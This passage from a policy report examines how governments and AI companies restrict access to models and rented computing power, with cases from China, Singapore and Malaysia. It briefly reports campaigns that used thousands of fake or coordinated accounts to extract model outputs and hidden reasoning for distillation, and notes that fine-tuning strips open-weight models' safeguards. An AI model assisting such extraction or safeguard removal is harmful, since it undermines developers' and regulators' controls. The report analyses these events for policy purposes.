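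A regulator has little power over these controls outside its borders, because the company that serves the model operates nearly all of them and produces the records. A can require an API seller on its territory to keep logs and block customers, but it cannot require this of a developer running its own machines in B. If that developer volunteers its logs, A cannot independently check them. Even honest logs may not show where a model ran, because the vendors in the study record the region that accepted and routed a request, not the machine that answered it.

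Better technical proof of which model produced an answer could eventually help. Secure hardware can attest to this, and Ansari estimates that vendors could offer it for hosted models within two or three years. Cryptographic proofs that reveal neither the model nor the question would take perhaps five to ten years. But someone in B would still have to install the technology, and governments would have to agree to recognise one another's certificates.

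Monitoring requests also intrudes on lawful users more than counting chips does. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but it can agree to keep no content for some customers. A law firm might need such an arrangement to protect its clients. Even 30 days can be too short for an investigator. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and a log kept under this policy would have been deleted by then.

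### Country lists and ownership rules

The main American developers already restrict customers under their own policies. OpenAI publishes a list of the places where its API is available. It may block accounts that use its services from a country not on the list, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. The list includes Afghanistan and clearly does not rank countries by how well they regulate AI.

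Anthropic also considers who owns a customer. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations that are controlled, through ownership, from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. The restriction is private and depends on where a customer's owners have their headquarters. Anthropic's reason for it is that Chinese law can oblige a company to share data or help the intelligence services.

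Ownership can be difficult to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software business in Malaysia. The Chinese company's share of the Malaysian profits is only 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. A test that multiplied the shares would miss the Malaysian business, while a control test would catch it. Anthropic's wording points to a control test, but applying one requires ownership records that a customer may not provide.

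In July 2026 the Financial Times revealed how much the developers' policies differed. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed to the newspaper that they were supplying Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies were on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* explains that the sales were legal because US controls applied to named companies and places, and did not cover Singapore. The November chip rule might now affect similar sales if the models run on enough chips outside the United States.

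OpenAI defended its policy by saying, "We don’t think nationality alone should decide access." It blocks direct use from China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* adds that in June OpenAI had suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, or using one model's answers to train a competing model. OpenAI also reported them to the US government.

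Both sides of the debate over whether a cut-off can be enforced can cite the suspension. OpenAI knew who these customers were, noticed a suspicious pattern and cut them off, which would have been harder if they had used hidden accounts. However, the customers may already have collected what they wanted by then.

Anthropic's stricter rule did not keep everyone out either. Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, gave employees Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). Anthropic also told Congress it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude.

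OpenAI faced a more thinly spread campaign. On 24 and 25 July it recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 accounts, all trying to extract the hidden reasoning of its models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). A limit on each account would hardly catch this, since each made only about four requests on average. OpenAI had to find the pattern across accounts, and eventually connected more than 15,000 users to it. By 28 July, four weeks after the activity began, OpenAI had stopped it completely.

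These episodes suggest that an API seller can make large-scale use expensive and unreliable for an excluded developer but cannot stop it entirely. That may be enough if the developer needs the API for a product whose paying customers would not tolerate sudden suspensions, but it is not enough if a few days of access would let the developer copy a useful ability.

Stricter enforcement also burdens lawful users. OpenAI says that people who opened accounts in supported countries may have trouble logging in when they travel. Since July, Anthropic has been able to demand government identification and biometric data from users of its personal plans, though not from business subscribers, as Techzine reports. Neither method is quick to apply to existing customers, which is why Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June, as Fortune (2026) describes. A Singaporean business with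 a Chinese majority owner loses access to Claude even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. Sellers also lose money. An Anthropic executive put the cost of the ownership rule in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

### Resellers and cloud marketplaces

A reseller knows who its customer is, but the model's developer may see only the reseller's account. If neither shares what it knows, an excluded company can buy access to the same model under another contract.

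In 2024, Liu and Osawa reported in *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China* that Chinese businesses could still get OpenAI's models by signing up for Microsoft's cloud service, even though OpenAI had announced that it would stop Chinese developers from using its technology covertly. Anthropic's ownership rule does cover customers who come through cloud companies, according to The Decoder, but Chinese companies still used cloud providers, among other routes, to reach Claude. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic works with its partners to find and ban such accounts. How well the rule works therefore depends on the partners' records.

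OpenAI tightened its conditions in the *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November. Services that give other people direct access to its models, such as routers that pass each request to one of several models, now need OpenAI's permission first, according to Infobae. Apps that use a model in their own features don't need permission. The bookkeeping company could therefore keep serving the accountant without applying, but a small business that resold general access would have to apply.

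If resellers need the developer's permission, the developer can ask how they check their customers. But small resellers then depend on a supplier that may compete with them. A government could reduce that danger by specifying the checks in law and requiring developers to accept any reseller that carries them out. The checks would still miss an excluded company that used an approved app for ordinary work, though the app would be much less useful for training a model or building a rival service.

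### App stores and network blocking

App stores can cut most casual users in A off from the developer in B. They know which developer published an app and which country a customer's account belongs to, so they don't need to know who the customer is or what they ask the AI. The Berlin case showed that a store may refuse a regulator's request, but the TikTok law showed that a clear order with large penalties can work within hours.

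Once an app is removed from app stores, copies already on people's phones may stop receiving security updates. Users who keep a badly supervised app would then have an older and perhaps less safe version.

Network operators can also block the developer's website and API, but only by address, because encryption hides the questions and answers. Users can get round such a block with a virtual private network. An app in A can also get round it by sending its users' questions to its own server in another country, which passes them to B. Network operators in A then see only traffic to the app's server.

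Even a country as experienced in censorship as China can miss a lot. It had long blocked ChatGPT, yet developers there could still use OpenAI's API until the company itself cut them off in July 2024, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. OpenAI could stop these requests more precisely than the state's network blocks had. But A cannot expect such help from a developer in B that wants to keep its customers.

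Blocking can also harm people who have nothing to do with AI, because many services share a cloud provider's IP addresses. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, it blocked millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google and disrupted unrelated businesses. Blocking a domain name is more precise but easier to get round.

### Open-weight models after release

A ban on an open-weight model can affect four different things, and each has its own limits:

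- **New downloads.** A model site can take the files down, but earlier downloads and copies on other sites remain.
- **Hosted copies.** A can order a cloud company on its territory to stop running the model for customers. A customer with suitable machines can run it privately, and others can look for a host abroad.
- **Future updates.** A can forbid its companies to obtain the developer's next version. Their old copy will still work, but it will gradually fall behind and may keep flaws that the developer has since corrected.
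- **The developer's revenue.** A can stop its residents from paying the developer for a hosted service or support. It cannot take away money the developer never earned from free copies.

The third and fourth are the most useful for pressuring a developer in B. A could block the developer's own paid service while letting companies in A host the model. Users would keep a familiar tool, their data would stay in A, and the developer would lose the sales. This would be a poor solution if the model itself were dangerous, because its dangerous abilities would still be available.

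Some of the controls that work for a hosted model stop working once someone downloads the model. Ansari finds that further training can remove a model's built-in safeguards. Controls outside the model can remain, such as a cloud company's power to close an account, but they apply only to people who use a cloud company.

Checks on large rentals do little to control the use of open-weight models, because many capable ones can run on a single server with eight data-centre chips. That is about 1 per cent of the number of H100s that triggers a US licence requirement. Smaller models run on a laptop. A rule strict enough to cover these machines would also apply to universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

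Open-weight models also limit what a government can achieve by withholding closed ones. A developer that loses an American API can switch to the best model it can download, so it loses only the difference between the two. That difference varies by task, and there may be no loss where the hosted models refuse the work, as Hugging Face found after the attack on its systems. If the best open-weight models were a year behind closed ones on some other task, a cut-off would delay the developer's access to each new ability by about a year. The delay would shrink if the gap narrowed, and grow much longer if developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

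### Which measures reduce, delay or move access

The effects described below are those of one fairly large market acting alone. If more countries took part, most of the measures would be stronger, especially those a developer can avoid by finding a supplier abroad.

| Measure | Main effect | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and refusals for large computing rentals | Reduces access for large training runs on covered machines; moves some abroad | Providers elsewhere, the developer's own chips, and rentals below the threshold |
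| API restrictions by country | Mostly moves access | Foreign subsidiaries and resellers |
| API restrictions by ownership, with identity checks | Reduces open commercial use; delays determined users | Accounts that conceal their real owner |
| Approval of resellers and cloud marketplaces | Reduces direct access to the model | Ordinary apps that use the model, and resellers with poor checks |
| Removal from app stores | Reduces casual use; moves other users to the website | The website, the API and installed apps |
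| Network blocking | Reduces casual use; moves determined users to indirect routes | Private networks and services that relay requests |
| Removal of open-weight files | Delays new users | Existing copies and other download sites |
| Ban on hosting an open-weight model | Moves access; reduces it for users without machines of their own | Private servers and foreign hosts |
| Ban on obtaining new versions | Delays access to improvements | The current version, and copies of new ones from other countries |
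| Ban on paying the developer | Reduces its revenue; moves users to free copies | Any open-weight model it has released |

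## What cutting off access does to developers and their governments

By 3 December 2026, the US rule on rented computing power had been in force for two weeks. Data centres with existing restricted customers have until February to get a licence, so those customers may still be using much of the computing power the rule targets. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gives a longer record, but lasted only 18 days. Most claims about the effects of either event are forecasts, or come from people with a stake in the answer.

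### Late models at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the US rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule took effect too late in November to explain much of the delay so far. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation.

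Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, a quarter of the number planned for GLM-5.5. The company claims it performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu may need less foreign computing power than the forecasts assume.

Moonshot, a Beijing developer that rents most of its computing power abroad when it can, is more exposed. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on that schedule K4 would follow in January 2027. A person who knows its operations told Reuters to expect K4 around mid-2027 instead. Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule does not go that far, because it still allows smaller rentals and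 licensed ones.

In the most concrete change so far, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information, a US news site. Moonshot declined to comment. It has also stepped up its search for machines in Europe, according to Reuters, though large rentals of American chips need a US licence there too.

Moonshot has reportedly found it easier to switch the models it distills from than the machines it uses. As Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder, it began distilling from Google's and Meta's models, one of Reuters' sources said. Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for K3's performance.

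These two pressures affect a developer at different times. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, which refines a finished model for particular tasks, so blocking it can slow the next update. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, needs far more computing power. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution therefore expects the computing rule to matter most for future flagship models. If he is right, its main effects will not be visible until well into 2027.

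### From rented chips to home-made ones

The evidence about an earlier restriction is better. In April 2025 the United States moved to limit sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Alibaba, ByteDance and others then did more of their training in South-east Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report. The restriction moved their training abroad but did not stop it. DeepSeek kept training in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans.

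Alibaba now seems to be moving some training to China. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company is training its next Qwen models with its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. But Wu has an incentive to reassure investors, and he did not say that the company was using only those chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Alibaba and Moonshot rely more than their competitors on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Outsiders probably won't be able to determine which chips trained the new Qwen models, even by testing them.

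Companies that only build applications have noticed little effect. Jia Zijian, who founded an education-technology firm, told AFP that very few such companies train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the most powerful chips.

### Whether Huawei can replace American chips

Analysts disagree about how soon Chinese chips could make up for the lost computing power. Somala and Bye of Epoch AI, a research group, expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls limit the manufacturing it depends on. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), they estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 4 per cent of Nvidia's, somewhat more than in the estimate Feith gave the Senate.

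ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports Eric Xu's claim that Huawei's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, and his admission that Huawei cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers. Analysts predict that domestic chips will supply 90 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

Domestic chips can have a large share of the Chinese market even during a severe shortage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese customers want 100 units of computing power, domestic companies can supply 27 and customers can import 3. Domestic chips then have 90 per cent of the market, but customers are still 70 units short.

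Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should show whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through a long training run. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones at first, but Chinese companies to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Less vulnerability would weaken a restriction meant to improve oversight. If a home state needs three years to build a competent regulator and its developers can replace foreign chips in the same period, the government could wait for the new chips instead of building the regulator.

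Some of this shift would have happened without the November rule. Chinese officials were already pressing companies to buy domestic chips while Nvidia waited for permission to sell the H200 in China.

### China's talks and Europe's plans

China has considered restricting access in the other direction. In June its commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to China's best models, including open-weight and unreleased ones. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* also describes a panel of Chinese experts that proposed three levels of control in May. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, but more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China or not be released. In July the ministry was still considering which models to cover and when to begin.

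The panel met before the June shutdown and long before the November rule, so neither event could have prompted its proposal. A security review might lead Chinese officials to examine models they now ignore, which would improve oversight slightly. But the talks were about keeping valuable technology in China. Foreign researchers would be able to test fewer Chinese models, and nothing reported about the talks involved sharing safety evidence with other governments.

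In Europe, the June shutdown strengthened an existing policy. European leaders had announced a plan shortly beforehand to rely less on American cloud services, chips and models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the shutdown "further underlines Europe’s need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In early 2025, European leaders had promised to mobilise about €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five very large data centres. By July the EU had postponed the tender for those data centres several times, and construction was not due to start until 2027.

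These plans would change Europe's suppliers without changing who supervises them. The AI Office began questioning developers in August, but the AI Act had set that date long before the shutdown. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested to the G7 that "trusted partners" could have privileged access to the newest American models. Access would then depend on relations with Washington, and partners would not necessarily learn more about what happens inside American laboratories.

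### Malaysia looks inside its data centres

Malaysia's government has changed more than any other, and quickly. Industry estimates suggest that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Its regulations have never required operators to name the companies using their machines, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

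| Date | What Malaysia did | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Confirmed that data centres could lease to any customer under Malaysian law | No new control |
| July 2025 | Required permits for American AI chips leaving the country | Chip smuggling |
| 12 November 2026 | Announced a planned law on disclosure by data centres | Information about chips and electricity |
| Late November 2026 | Had operators told not to serve seven companies on a US blacklist | Supply to those companies |
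| 1 December 2026 | Asked the United States who was importing Nvidia's AI chips | Cooperation on chip controls |

The seven companies are Singapore-based Megaspeed, the subject of the Entity List dispute in Washington, and six related businesses. One of the six is its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the state of Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). On 12 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Six days later, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that an investigation was under way. Washington blacklisted Speedmatrix on 24 November.

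American pressure very probably explains the speed, but the November rule was not the only cause. Johari announced the disclosure law a week before the rule took effect, during the scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. By then, Malaysia was already expecting new US controls.

The planned law would cover each data centre's operator and location as well as its chip imports and electricity use. Johari later limited the chip disclosures to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027. The disclosures could be hard to check. Companies that rent out only space and power may not know who uses the machines, and The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power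 Disclosure* (2026) reports an objection that officials cannot work out the number of chips from electricity use. Johari had not said whether inspectors would visit or operators would have to report serial numbers.

These measures all concern chips, so none of them improves the oversight of AI developers. Malaysia is also the wrong place to look for better oversight, because it supplies the computing power, while the companies Washington wants to restrict have their home regulators in China.

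Cooperation between governments has increased a little, but only on chips. Malaysia said in mid-November that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about Megaspeed. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from American authorities during its investigation in 2025. On 1 December Johari told Malaysia's parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers, so American companies may have some of the information Malaysia lacks, and a state that wants foreign regulators to enforce its restrictions has to be willing to share what it knows.

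The clearest effects are on supply. Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres were on hold even before the rule took effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to favour American customers and operators without Chinese links.

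The cost to Malaysia as a whole may be modest. In the worst case considered by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, the country's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. In the same article, the finance minister still promised, "We will comply." This is reasonable evidence that a small threat to a national economy can prompt a quick response if the damage would fall heavily on an industry the government has been promoting.

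### A comparison with a way back

These results cannot show whether an oversight-based list would work, because none of the Chinese companies could regain access through better supervision. A change in Chinese oversight, or the lack of one, would therefore not be evidence for or against such a list.

Data centre operators have also lost a way to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule abolished the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which gave approved operators this right. Operators can still apply for individual licences, but they can no longer gain standing approval by vetting their customers well.

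The Chinese cases can still help estimate how much harm a cut-off does. By the end of 2027, it should be clearer how much of the lost computing power a large country can replace, but not necessarily whether its government would accept foreign inspections to get the rest back.

A useful study would compare countries with similar developers, similar dependence on foreign computing power and equally unhelpful regulators. Host states would offer every country the same technical help. They would send each regulator ten trial requests about known incidents before any restriction began, and ten more two years later. The figures below are invented.

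| Countries | Full replies before | Full replies after two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose access, and regain it by meeting published oversight criteria | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +5 |
| Lose access because of where their companies are based | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +2 |
| Keep access | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +2 |

Here losing access achieves nothing by itself, since the countries in the middle row improve no more than those that kept it. The chance to regain access accounts for the extra three replies. If the listed countries had also ended with four replies, the help alone would explain their progress and the restriction would have been pointless. Host states should also track where the excluded developers go, so that if a list fails, they can tell whether the developers found other suppliers or their government did not care about the loss.

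Such a comparison is unlikely, because few countries have large AI developers and governments do not choose whom to restrict at random. Host states could instead publish one set of criteria, begin restrictions in different years for different countries, and compare the countries already restricted with those not yet restricted. They would have to start measuring when they published the criteria, because some governments would reform early to avoid the restriction, as Thailand did with its fishing laws.

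BIS could run a smaller test without creating an oversight list. It could publish the conditions Malaysia and Thailand must meet to have the licence requirement for advanced chips lifted, and leave Indonesia's position unchanged for a year. BIS could still add these conditions after the comment period. The test would measure only how governments respond to chip controls, and three countries are too few for a firm conclusion. But it would provide the first evidence from this rule of what a government does when it knows how to get a restriction lifted.
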